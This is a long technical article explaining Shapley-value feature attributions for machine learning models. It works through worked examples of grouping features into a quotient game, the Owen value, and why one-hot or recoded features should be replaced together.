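# Shapley Values for Groups of Features

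## What does a Shapley value say about a model's output?

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the players who jointly produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and economists and political scientists have since used it to share out costs, profits and voting power. In machine learning, the players are usually a model's input features, such as the age, income and debts of a loan applicant, and the total is the difference between two of the model's outputs. Each feature receives a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to that difference. Features can also be grouped, so that all the facts about an applicant's debts, for example, count as one player, and the same formula is applied to the groups.

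### Players, coalitions and the formula

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of d players and a function v. Any subset S of N, including the empty set, is a coalition, and v assigns each coalition a number v(S), called its worth. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), the players are a company's employees, and v(S) is the profit on a day when only the employees in S come to work. If employee i joins S, the profit changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the marginal contribution of i to S. This contribution usually depends on who else is present; for example, a cook adds much more profit to a restaurant with four waiters than to one with none.

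A player therefore has many marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the others, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of them:

φᵢ(v) = Σ W(|S|, d) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every coalition S without i,

where W(k, d) = k!(d − k − 1)!/d! and |S| is the number of players in S.

The weight W(k, d) comes from counting the orders in which the d players can arrive one at a time, with all d! orders equally likely. For a coalition S of k players, exactly these players arrive before i in k!(d − k − 1)! orders, because they can arrive in k! ways and the players after i can arrive in (d − k − 1)! ways. Dividing by d! gives W(k, d), so φᵢ is the average of what i adds on arrival, taken over all orders. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines the value directly in these terms, as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed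 at random. The orders are only a device for averaging. Each coalition size gets the same total weight. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the two coalitions of one other player have 1/6 each, and the coalition of both others has 1/3.

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives an example from politics. A parliament has 100 seats and needs 51 votes to pass a bill. One party holds 35 seats and five small parties hold 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass a bill and 0 if it cannot. When the parties enter the chamber in random order, the large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if it enters third or fourth. This is because it has only 48 votes with one small party, and four small parties already have 52 without it. Its Shapley value is therefore 2/6, or 1/3, and each small party gets 2/15.

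### Four properties that single out the rule

There are many ways to average marginal contributions, and many ways to divide a total without looking at marginal contributions at all. The usual argument for Shapley's rule is that it is the only one with these four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole total. Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
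- Dummy: a player who never changes anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Linearity: the values of a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sums of the values. For games u and v and numbers α and β, φᵢ(αu + βv) = αφᵢ(u) + βφᵢ(v).

Game theorists often set v(∅) to zero, so the Shapley values sum to v(N). With models it is easier to leave v(∅) as it is. This does not change the Shapley values, because a constant added to v cancels out of every marginal contribution.

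In *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, Laberge and Pequignot (2022) interpret the properties of Shapley values as rules for salaries. Employees who do no work earn nothing, and equally productive employees earn the same. Someone who works for two companies earns the sum of two salaries, and neither salary depends on how the other job is going.

Shapley's uniqueness proof covered superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. Models do not fit that restriction, since switching a feature to its new value can easily lower the output. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) gave a simpler proof that covers all games. The name "efficiency" comes from the older setting. As Serrano points out, without superadditivity the full set of players need not be the most productive arrangement, and the property only requires that the values add up.

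Linearity is the hardest of the properties to justify as a matter of fairness. Serrano describes it as mostly a mathematical convenience, and reports that in 1985 Peyton Young derived the same rule after replacing linearity and the dummy property with the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) also makes a practical case for linearity in models, using ensembles of decision trees. A random forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs, so one would expect a feature's value for the forest to be the average of its values for the trees.

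### Turning a model into a game

A model takes a list of feature values and returns a number. It does not accept a coalition as input, so before anyone can compute Shapley values they have to decide what v(S) is when some features are absent. Baseline Shapley, the version that Sundararajan and Najmi define and that Laberge and Pequignot adopt, needs two complete inputs: the explained input x, whose output is in question, and a baseline z to compare it with. A replace function r mixes the two. For a coalition S of features,

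r(S)ᵢ = xᵢ if feature i is in S, and r(S)ᵢ = zᵢ if it is not.

The result is a hybrid input, with some values from x and the rest from z. The worth of a coalition is the output of the model h at that hybrid input: v(S) = h(r(S)). This function v is the feature game. With every feature present the hybrid input is x itself, and with none present it is z, so efficiency gives

Σ φᵢ(v) = h(x) − h(z).

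The right-hand side is the output gap, and the Shapley values divide it among the features.

A feature that has the same value in x and z is a dummy in this game, because switching it changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that this can be useful for someone who has been refused a loan and may only want to hear about things they can change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age receives no credit or blame, and the other features account for the whole difference in the model's output.

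Values of this kind are used to answer contrastive questions. Laberge and Pequignot's example is why a model of stroke risk gives person A (x) a higher risk than person B (z). A value of 0.03 for blood pressure means that the difference in blood pressure between these two people contributes 0.03 to the difference in their predicted risk, averaged over the orders in which one could turn B's record into A's. It does not measure how much blood pressure affects the model's predictions in general, or estimate what would happen to A's health if A's blood pressure fell.

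A Shapley value explains the difference between a model's output and its output at a baseline, so two baselines can give different values that are each correct for their own comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider a model that multiplies two features, explained at (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2, because neither raises the output without the other. Against (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 because its value is the same as in the baseline, and the second gets the entire difference of 1.

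It is dangerous to pick a baseline without noticing that it defines a comparison. Chen and colleagues show this using an all-zeros baseline and a linear model that has gender as one of its inputs. If male is coded as 0, a man's gender gets a value of zero. If male is coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model, his gender gets a value of −10, because the baseline now represents a woman instead of a man.

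Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found a similar effect in a model trained on real loans, averaging the values over many baselines. The model gave one high-income applicant a default-risk score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. When they compared the applicant with loan applications in general, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all had values of 0.00, to two decimals. When they used only applications that the model accepted, these values were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest value in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11. Someone who saw only the first comparison might conclude that credit score had no part in the rejection.

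The uniqueness theorem doesn't help with this choice, because it picks one rule for dividing the total of a given game, and whoever sets up the explanation chooses the game. Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that when features vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy the four properties if these are stated for the model h rather than for the coalition game v. One is Integrated Gradients, which moves all the features from z to x together along a straight line and adds up each feature's effect on the way. For the cube of the sum of two features, with x = (5, 1) and z = (0, 0), it divides the gap of 216 into 180 and 36, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. To single out Baseline Shapley, they need two further properties. The first is that a change of units, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect the shares. The second is that if the model's output never falls as a feature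 rises, that feature's share never falls either. The need for these properties makes the case for the Shapley rule somewhat weaker than the theorem alone suggests, though the rule remains a reasonable and very widely used choice.

### A worked example

Take a model with three features and the formula

h(a, b, c) = 10 + 2a + 4c + 6ab + 12abc.

The explained input is x = (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is z = (0, 0, 0). The outputs are 34 and 10, so the gap is 24. Three features make eight coalitions, each with its own hybrid input:

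| Features taken from x | Hybrid input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| a | (1, 0, 0) | 12 |
| b | (0, 1, 0) | 10 |
| c | (0, 0, 1) | 14 |
| a, b | (1, 1, 0) | 18 |
| a, c | (1, 0, 1) | 16 |
| b, c | (0, 1, 1) | 14 |
| a, b, c | (1, 1, 1) | 34 |

These eight numbers are all that the Shapley formula needs. For feature a it gives

φₐ = 1/3 · (12 − 10) + 1/6 · (18 − 10) + 1/6 · (16 − 14) + 1/3 · (34 − 14) = 9.

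The same calculation by orders of arrival covers all three features at once. Each row below starts at the baseline output of 10 and shows how much the output changes as each feature is switched in turn.

| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| b, a, c | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| b, c, a | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| c, b, a | 20 | 0 | 4 |
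| Average | 9 | 7 | 8 |

Every row adds up to 24, because the steps go from 10 to 34 whatever the order. The averages therefore also add up to 24, which illustrates the efficiency property.

We can also get 9, 7 and 8 from the four properties without averaging. Sarpong and Commey sketch the standard uniqueness proof, which breaks a game into simple pieces. In each piece, a coalition earns a fixed amount if it contains every member of some set T, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T are dummies and get zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they share the amount equally. By linearity, we can then add up each player's shares across the pieces. In this example, the terms of h are already the pieces. The 2 requires only a, and the 4 only c. The 6 requires both a and b, so each gets 3. The 12 requires all three features, so each gets 4. The constant 10 is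 in both outputs and cancels. Feature a therefore gets 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, b gets 3 + 4 = 7, and c gets 4 + 4 = 8.

A feature's Shapley value can be very different from the effect of changing that feature alone. Switching only b from its baseline value leaves the output at 10, so a one-at-a-time test starting from the baseline z would give b zero. Starting from x and switching b back lowers the output from 34 to 16, a change of 18. Neither test divides the gap of 24 between the two outputs among the features, since the changes for the three features add up to 6 when we start from z and 54 when we start from x. The Shapley value of b is 7, which lies between the two results for b, and all of it is b's share of effects that also require other features.

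### Too many coalitions, too many small numbers

Exact calculation for three features needs eight model outputs. Each further feature doubles the number, so 20 features need about a million and 50 need about 10¹⁵. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features. Sampling some of the orders gives estimates for more features, and some types of model have exact shortcuts. But models with hundreds or thousands of inputs are now common, and neither approach solves the general problem.

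Even if Shapley values took no time to compute, they could still be hard to interpret. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) point out that when features are strongly related, the rule tends to spread their joint contribution over all of them, producing a long list of small values. Suppose a model averages twenty nearly identical sensor readings. If they all rise by the same amount, each gets a twentieth of the resulting change in the output, and a ranking of features could put every one of them below a minor input that has no duplicates. Jullum and colleagues give the example of a house price model that uses the distances to the nearest grocery store, public transport and gym. A buyer probably wants to know how the location affected the price, and has to work that out from several separate numbers. They propose grouping such features first, then computing one Shapley value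 for each group.

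## How does a partition of the features become a game between groups?

The Shapley formula requires a set of players and a worth for every coalition of them. To use groups of features as the players, someone must decide which features belong together. That is the only choice required, because the feature game v already assigns a worth to the combined features of any set of groups.

### Sorting the features into groups

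A partition divides the features into non-empty groups G₁, …, Gₘ so that each feature is in exactly one group. Suppose a loan model uses an applicant's age, income, total debt, number of open loans and number of missed payments. One possible partition puts age in the first group, income in the second and the three debt features in the third.

Each feature must belong to exactly one group. Suppose the model also used the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and we put it in both the income group and the debt group. If the income group were present and the debt group absent, the ratio would need its values from x and z at the same time. A feature left out of every group would keep its baseline value even with all the groups present, so the model would never receive the full input x, and the group values would generally not add up to the output gap.

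Laberge and Pequignot describe a partition with an indexing function I, which takes a feature and returns the number of its group. In the loan example, I(age) = 1 and I(total debt) = 3. For a set of groups A, the inverse I⁻¹(A) is the set of all features in those groups, so I⁻¹({1, 3}) contains age and the three facts about debt. In a program, the indexing function can be a list with one group number for each column of the data.

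### The group game and its Shapley values

Let M = {1, …, m} be the set of groups. The group game w gives each set A of groups the worth

w(A) = v(I⁻¹(A)) = h(r(I⁻¹(A))).

This is the model's output at the hybrid input that takes the features of the groups in A from x and the rest from z. Laberge and Pequignot illustrate this with eight features, numbered 0 to 7, in four groups. When two of the groups are present, the hybrid input takes features 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6 from x and features 1, 2 and 7 from z. They call each group a "super-feature" because all its features come from the same input.

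Every worth in the group game is therefore also a worth in the feature game. The group game leaves out the coalitions that contain some but not all of a group's features. Game theorists call w the quotient game.

The value of group j is its Shapley value in this game:

φⱼ(w) = Σ W(|A|, m) · [w(A ∪ {j}) − w(A)], summed over every set A of groups without j,

where W is the same weight as before, with m groups in place of d features. As Jullum and colleagues point out, |A| now counts groups and not the features inside them. A group of forty features and a group of one are each a single player, and the weights do not depend on how large they are. A group's value is the average change in the output when all of its features switch from z to x on arrival, over all m! orders of the groups.

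### The worked example with two groups

The model in the earlier example was h(a, b, c) = 10 + 2a + 4c + 6ab + 12abc, with x = (1, 1, 1) and z = (0, 0, 0). If a and b form one group and c is a group by itself, there are four sets of groups:

| Groups taken from x | Hybrid input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| {a, b} | (1, 1, 0) | 18 |
| {c} | (0, 0, 1) | 14 |
| {a, b} and {c} | (1, 1, 1) | 34 |

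With two players, both weights in the formula are 1/2. The group values are

φ for {a, b} = 1/2 · (18 − 10) + 1/2 · (34 − 14) = 14,

φ for {c} = 1/2 · (14 − 10) + 1/2 · (34 − 18) = 10.

They add up to 24, which is the output gap.

This calculation uses only four of the eight feature coalitions. It leaves out {a}, {b}, {a, c} and {b, c} because each contains only one of a and b. Their outputs, 12, 10, 16 and 14, could have been anything without changing the group values. For example, the model 10 + 8a + 4c + 12ac ignores b completely, but it still produces 10, 18, 14 and 34 at the four hybrid inputs in the table. It therefore gives the same group game as the original model, with the same group values of 14 and 10.

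We can also find the group values in the earlier table of six orders. In four of them (abc, bac, cab and cba), a and b arrive next to each other. Together they add 8 in the first two and 20 in the last two, for an average of 14. In the other two orders, c arrives between a and b, which cannot happen when a and b are one player. For any partition, a group's value is the average of what its features add in total, over all the orders in which each group's features arrive consecutively.

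### What the four properties say about groups

The group game w is an ordinary cooperative game with the groups as players. Shapley's theorem holds whatever the players are, so the group values exist, and no other rule has the four properties for all games between m groups. Every game u between the groups is the group game of some feature game. One such feature game gives each set of features the value that u assigns to the collection of groups the set completely contains.

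Efficiency now means that the group values add up to w(M) − w(∅). This is still the output gap h(x) − h(z), but divided among groups instead of individual features.

The dummy property gives a value of zero to a group that never changes the output, whichever other groups are present. Laberge and Pequignot prove that a group made up entirely of dummy features is a dummy group. Switching the features one at a time never changes the output, so switching them all together doesn't change it either. Any group whose features all have the same values in x and z is therefore a dummy group. Removing a dummy player from a game leaves the other players' Shapley values unchanged, so if three of ten groups are identical in x and z, the calculation needs only the other seven.

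However, a dummy group can contain features that matter. In the model a − b + c, with every feature going from 0 to 1, a has a Shapley value of 1 and b has −1. Changing a and b together leaves the output the same whether c is 0 or 1, so the group {a, b} is a dummy and gets zero.

Symmetry gives equal values to two groups that add the same amount to every set of the other groups. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) defines symmetric groups this way, using only the game between groups. The features inside the groups don't have to match, and the groups can have different sizes. Suppose a model adds the average of twenty sensor readings to the reading of a single gauge. If all twenty-one readings rise by the same amount, the group of twenty sensors and the gauge get the same value. But if a model adds up three features that each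 rise by 1, a group of two gets 2 and the remaining feature gets 1, even though the three features are symmetric in the feature game.

Linearity applies when two models use the same partition, x and z. If h = αf + βg, the group game of h is the same weighted sum of the group games of f and g, and each group's value under h is the same weighted sum of its values under f and g.

### Each partition has its own game

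All four properties concern the groups within one partition. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to methods of this kind for explaining AI systems, warn that changing the partition changes the game, so that scores from different partitions are not directly comparable. The example model has three features, which can form five partitions:

| Partition | Values, in the same order |
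|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 9, 7, 8 |
| {a, b}, {c} | 14, 10 |
| {a, c}, {b} | 15, 9 |
| {b, c}, {a} | 13, 11 |
| {a, b, c} | 24 |

Feature c has a value of 8 when all the features are separate and 10 when a and b form a group, even though the model is the same. The difference comes from the term 12abc, which needs all three features and is therefore split equally among the players. Feature c gets 4 of the 12 when there are three players and 6 when there are two, plus all of the term 4c in both cases. A feature's value can therefore depend on how the other features are grouped. Readers can easily overlook this if a report shows c in its own row and they take its value for an ordinary feature value.

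The first and last rows of the table are extreme cases. Giménez and Puente (2017), in *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value*, call them the trivial coalition structures. If every feature is its own group, the group game is the feature game and the group values are the ordinary Shapley values. If all the features form one group, that group is the only player and gets the entire gap, so the calculation gives only the difference between two model outputs. Useful partitions are between these extremes, and there are many of them, since ten features have 115,975 partitions.

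### How much grouping saves

In the group game, each group is either present or absent, so m groups have 2ᵐ coalitions, compared with 2ᵈ for d separate features. Jullum and colleagues give the example of 50 features in 5 groups, where grouping cuts the number of coalitions by a factor of 2⁴⁵, or more than 10¹³. Exact calculation then needs 32 model outputs instead of about 10¹⁵. At a thousand outputs per second, that takes a fraction of a second rather than more than 35,000 years.

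The number of features no longer affects the number of coalitions. Five groups have 32 coalitions whether they contain fifty features or fifty thousand, although a model with more inputs may take longer to run. The amount of computation still doubles with each additional group, so the practical limit of around 20 features becomes a limit of around 20 groups. Jullum and colleagues suggest reducing hundreds or thousands of features to about half a dozen groups. They accept that this can hide the contribution of a single feature that someone cares about, but they think the benefits far outweigh the risk of oversimplifying when there are many features.

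### Where the construction comes from

Game theorists studied groups of players long before anyone used Shapley values to explain models. In *Cooperative games with coalition structures*, Aumann and Dreze (1974) consider games whose players have already split into groups. They call the partition a coalition structure, and later authors often call the groups unions. One of Aumann and Dreze's examples is academia, which is divided by country partly because many professors prefer to live in their home country, even if a foreign university would pay them more.

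In Aumann and Dreze's analysis, each union divides its own worth among its members and transfers none to other unions. They prove that only one rule then satisfies suitably adapted versions of Shapley's properties. That rule gives each player the Shapley value of the smaller game played only by the members of that player's union.

This approach defines no game between the groups, so it can't divide an output gap between them. In the worked example, {a, b} alone raises the output by 8 and c alone raises it by 4. The remaining 12 appears only when both groups are present, so neither group would get it.

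Owen (1977), in *Values of Games with a Priori Unions*, uses groups differently. His unions are players who are more likely to act together, for example because of personal or political affinities, but the unions also cooperate with each other. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) credit him as the first to analyse this in two stages. The unions first play the quotient game, and each receives its Shapley value in that game, which is the group value. Each union then shares this payoff among its members, whose final payoffs are now known as the Owen value.

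*The proportional partitional Shapley value* (Alonso-Meijide, Carreras and colleagues, 2014) compares the two approaches with a game about gloves. Player 1 has two right gloves, players 2 and 3 have one left glove each, and every matching pair is worth 1. Suppose players 1 and 2 form a union. Under Aumann and Dreze's rule, the union has one pair and gets 1, while player 3 has no pair and gets 0. The second pair that the union could make with player 3 doesn't count. In the quotient game, the union adds 1 if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives second, so it gets the average, 3/2. Player 3 adds 0 or 1 and gets 1/2. The total is 2, the worth of both pairs.

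The better approach depends on the situation. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues also describe villages that join to reach the 5,000 inhabitants they need for a health centre. Once these unions have formed, they have nothing to bargain over with each other, so it makes sense to treat them separately. A model's output at x depends on all the features at once, so Owen's first stage is the natural choice for explaining it.

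A related method merges only one group and leaves the other players separate. *Group Vitality Indices* (2026) attributes it to Marichal and colleagues, who published it in 2007. It can show whether some players gain by acting together, but it doesn't compare groups with each other, and it saves much less computation than merging every group. Merging 10 of 50 features still leaves 41 players and more than two trillion coalitions.

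In February 2021, Jullum and colleagues applied the game between groups to explain individual predictions. For each coalition, they average the model's output over the values that the absent features are likely to have, given the features that are present, so their feature game differs from the baseline game used here. The grouping step is the same because it works with any feature game v.

In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) extend the quotient game to a family of linear rules that includes Shapley's, and to two ways of averaging over absent features. They prove that both ways lead to the same group game if the groups are statistically independent, even when the features inside a group are strongly related.

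They also work out what happens when the empty coalition has a worth other than zero, as it usually does with a model. The Shapley formula then subtracts an equal share of that worth from what each player would get if it were zero. In the worked example, setting w(∅) to 0 instead of 10 would give the groups 19 and 15, which add up to the full output of 34. Subtracting 5 from each gives 14 and 10 again.

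Laberge and Pequignot (2022) contributed the version defined above, with a single baseline z. They were mainly interested in decision trees, for which a fast algorithm called TreeSHAP already computed Shapley values for separate features. TreeSHAP could not handle groups, so they used the indexing function to adapt it. If every feature is its own group, their algorithm reduces to the version of TreeSHAP they started from.

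## Why are all the features in a group replaced at the same time?

A group that counts as one player is either in a coalition or out of it, so the group game does not define a worth for inputs that take some of a group's features from x and the rest from z. This follows from the definition, but it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer the group game.

If we instead computed a Shapley value for every feature and added up the values in each group, the sums could depend on inputs that describe nothing real and on arbitrary choices about how to record the data. The sums would still add up to the output gap.

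### Several columns for one fact

Many models accept only numbers, so a category such as a car's colour must first be converted to numbers. The usual method is one-hot encoding, which creates one column for each colour. The column for the car's colour contains 1 and the others contain 0. Laberge and Pequignot describe one-hot encoding as an important use for groups, partly because the decision trees in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, did not accept categories directly.

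Suppose that cars are red, blue or green, and that a decision tree computes a score for each customer from the colour of their car and their income:

- If red = 1, the output is 8 for a high income and 4 for a low income.
- If red = 0 and blue = 1, the output is 2.
- If red = 0 and blue = 0, the output is 12 for a high income and 0 for a low income.

The last rule is for green cars. The explained input x is a customer with a red car and a high income, and the baseline z is a customer with a blue car and a low income. Their outputs are 8 and 2, so the gap is 6. The green column contains 0 for both customers, which makes it a dummy, and the other three columns give eight hybrid inputs:

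| Columns taken from x | Red | Blue | Income | Colour of the car | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | low | blue | 2 |
| red | 1 | 1 | low | red and blue | 4 |
| blue | 0 | 0 | low | none | 0 |
| income | 0 | 1 | high | blue | 2 |
| red, blue | 1 | 0 | low | red | 4 |
| red, income | 1 | 1 | high | red and blue | 8 |
| blue, income | 0 | 0 | high | none | 12 |
| red, blue, income | 1 | 0 | high | red | 8 |

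Half of these inputs are impossible, because in them the car has two colours or none. The Shapley formula uses all eight inputs and gives 1 to the red column, 1 to the blue column and 4 to income. The values for colour therefore sum to 2.

If the colour columns form a group, only the four possible inputs remain. The group values are

φ for colour = 1/2 · (4 − 2) + 1/2 · (8 − 2) = 4,

φ for income = 1/2 · (2 − 2) + 1/2 · (8 − 4) = 2.

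Both methods divide the same gap of 6, but they disagree about whether colour or income contributed more to it.

The disagreement comes from one of the six orders of arrival. In the order blue, income, red, the blue column switches to 0 first, which leaves a car with no colour. Income arrives next and raises the output from 0 to 12, whereas in the other five orders it adds either 0 or 4. The outputs 0 and 12 come from the rule for green cars, although neither customer has a green car.

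We can check this by changing only that rule. If its output is p for a high income and q for a low income, the summed value for colour is 4 − (p − q)/6 and the value of income is 2 + (p − q)/6. The group values are 4 and 2 whatever p and q are, so the two methods agree only when p and q are equal. Having a red car instead of a blue one raises the score at either income, from 2 to 4 or from 2 to 8. Yet with p = 36 and q = 0, the summed value for colour is −2, which wrongly suggests that the red car lowers the score.

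Laberge and Pequignot prove a general version of this for decision trees. An input can reach some leaves only if it takes one feature of a group from x and another feature of the same group from z. Replacing whole groups never produces such an input, so these leaves don't affect any group value, and an algorithm for group values can ignore them. The leaves for green cars are an example, since they need red = 0 from the baseline and blue = 0 from the explained input.

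The impossible cars cause a further problem. Suppose that another tree tests the blue column before the red one and is otherwise the same. The two trees agree about every real car, but a car that is both red and blue now gets 2 instead of 4 or 8. This changes all three separate values:

| Method | Red | Blue | Colour in total | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate columns, red tested first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
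| Separate columns, blue tested first | −2/3 | 10/3 | 8/3 | 10/3 |
| Colour as a group, either tree | | | 4 | 2 |

The two trees make the same predictions for real customers, but the red column has a positive value in one tree and a negative value in the other.

Analysts often leave out one column, such as green, because red = 0 and blue = 0 already imply that the car is green. The inputs that had no colour then describe green cars, which do exist. However, the separate values stay the same, and a comparison between a red car and a blue car still depends on the outputs for green cars.

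### Is adding up the columns a mistake?

Adding up the values of one-hot columns is common practice. The R package shapviz, from ModelOriented, has a function that adds up SHAP values (the usual name for Shapley values of a model's features), and its manual gives one-hot columns as the typical use. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, also add up the values of the columns for race to estimate its total effect on a prediction.

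There is a good reason to want a single number for a group. In one example, a medical model has one column for "smoker = yes" and another for "smoker = no". An explanation of a non-smoker's low risk may give a large value to both columns, reporting the same fact twice. It may also give most of the credit to one column and little to the other, for no medical reason. Adding up the values produces one number for smoking, but those values were still calculated using impossible inputs, such as a patient who is both a smoker and a non-smoker.

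*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) calls the practice "generally not justified and false". The authors tested it on a model with three numerical features and one categorical feature, where the category determines the coefficients of the numerical features. The Shapley values changed sign depending on the encoding, and often had the wrong sign compared with the values for the original categorical feature. The differences were large for almost all of the 1,000 new observations.

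Encoding a category as several columns changes the Shapley values because it changes the number of players and creates coalitions with partial information, such as knowing that a car is not blue but not knowing its colour. Impossible cars can't be the cause, because Amoukou and colleagues use the same kind of feature game as Jullum and colleagues. It averages over likely values of the absent features, so impossible cars have zero probability. Amoukou and colleagues prove that treating the columns as one player restores the values of the original model, both for the category and for the other feature.

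*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves a corresponding result for averages that ignore how the absent features depend on the present ones. If each set of one-hot columns forms a group, the group game is the same as the feature game of a model that takes the categories directly as input. The paper calls adding up the columns' Shapley values "a common misconception".

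I think "misconception" is fair if the analyst wants the Shapley value of the original category. The summed value is well defined, and for some models it equals the group value, as it does for the tree when p and q are equal. But an analyst can't tell from the summed value alone whether the two are equal.

The same argument applies to embeddings, which represent each category by a list of learned numbers. If a model represents each type of pet by eight numbers, an input that combines four of the numbers for a dog with four for a hamster generally represents no animal. Laberge and Pequignot also put these numbers into one group, because they consider the individual coordinates uninterpretable.

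### Different records of the same information

One-hot encoding is only one way the same information can take different forms. A lender might record late payments by how late they were, or by the total and the number that were very late. Either record can be calculated from the other, so one would expect late payments to get the same credit either way.

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, prove that group values have this property for any invertible recoding inside a group. Let q be the recoding, and let g be the original model adapted to read recoded inputs, so that g(q(y)) = h(y) for every input y. For a set A of groups, let y(A) be the hybrid input made from x and z, and let y′(A) be the one made from q(x) and q(z). Then

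y′(A) = q(y(A)),

g(y′(A)) = g(q(y(A))) = h(y(A)) = w(A).

The first line holds because each group comes entirely from x or entirely from z, so recoding before the mixing gives the same result as recoding after it. The second line shows that every set of groups keeps its worth, so all the group values stay the same, including those of groups that were not recoded.

If the features in a group are replaced separately, the first line can fail, because a recoded group with half its features from q(x) and half from q(z) may not correspond to any hybrid of the original inputs.

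The paper's example with late payments uses the model

σ(−10 + short + 2 · long + income),

where "short" is the number of payments less than three months late, "long" is the number more than three months late, and σ is the logistic function. This function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and it is already very close to 0 at −10 and to 1 at 10. The explained input has short = 0, long = 40 and income = 20, and the baseline is zero for all three.

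"Short" is a dummy here because it is 0 in both inputs. "Long" and income can each raise the output from about 0 to about 1 without the other, so they get about 1/2 each. The summed value for late payments is therefore about 1/2.

Now suppose that the lender records the total number of late payments instead of "short". The same model becomes

σ(−10 + total + long + income),

and the explained input becomes (40, 40, 20). Any one of the three features is now enough to raise the output to about 1, so each gets about 1/3, and the summed value for late payments rises to about 2/3. The paper prints the recoded input as (20, 20, 20), which does not follow from its own recoding matrix, but the summed value is about 2/3 at that point as well.

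One of the new hybrid inputs has 0 late payments in total but 40 that are more than three months late. In the original record, this would mean −40 payments less than three months late. If the two late-payment features form a group, this input never occurs, and the group value is about 1/2 for both records.

Chen and colleagues also study a real, public credit dataset in which three columns count the payments that were 30–59, 60–89, and 90 or more days late. A lender could just as well count the payments that were at least 30, 60, and 90 days late. If we replaced these new columns separately, a hybrid customer could have more payments at least 90 days late than payments at least 30 days late.

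Ratios are another common case. In an example about bankruptcy, the model is

σ(−10 + 3 · assets + 4 · earnings + 5 · sales),

with all three features at 5 in the explained input and 0 in the baseline. Each feature can raise the output to nearly 1 without the others, and assets and earnings have a summed value of about 0.66. Analysts often replace earnings with the ratio of earnings to assets, which is 1 in the explained input. The ratio has no effect while assets are 0, so assets and sales now share most of the credit, and the summed value for assets and the ratio falls to about 0.50. The group value is about 0.50 in both versions.

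The baseline company in this example has no assets, so its ratio is 0/0, which the published figures appear to treat as 0. The recoding is therefore not strictly invertible there, but this does not affect the comparison because the recoded model still gives the same outputs at the four inputs that the group game uses.

Only some recodings change the summed values from Integrated Gradients, the straight-line method. The paper proves that these values stay the same when the recoding consists of adding, subtracting and rescaling features, as with the late payments, because such a recoding keeps straight lines straight. Taking a ratio generally bends them, and in the bankruptcy example the summed value changes from 0.58 to 0.49.

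### Recodings that lose information

The proof covers only reversible recodings. Hwang and colleagues used US survey data to study recodings that discard information. In one case, age was the most important feature in the explanation of a person's predicted income. They then sorted the ages into 12 ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. Age fell to fifth place, even though the model hadn't changed. In a model that predicts public health insurance coverage, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

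Putting the columns for race into one group would not prevent this, because an explanation cannot show a difference between two categories that have already been merged.

The result also concerns a single model written in two notations. But people usually recode the data before training a model. Amoukou and colleagues point out that training on recoded data generally produces a different model, so even the group values may change.

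### Mixes between groups

Replacing a group's features together avoids inputs that mix values from x and z within the group. It still creates inputs that take one group from x and another from z, and these can be just as implausible. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a person's marital status could be "never married" while their relationship to the household is "husband". If these two features are in different groups, the model still has to produce an output for this combination.

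Suppose that x is a married husband with an output of 10, and z is a person who has never married and lives outside a family, with an output of 4. A married person living outside a family gets 6, and the never-married husband gets some number u. The group values are then

φ for marital status = 1/2 · (6 − 4) + 1/2 · (10 − u) = 6 − u/2,

φ for relationship = 1/2 · (u − 4) + 1/2 · (10 − 6) = u/2.

If u is 4, marital status gets 4 and relationship gets 2. If u is 12, marital status gets 0 and relationship gets the full gap of 6. The training data contains no such husbands, so little keeps u at a sensible level. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) notes that models are typically unstable on inputs unlike their training data.

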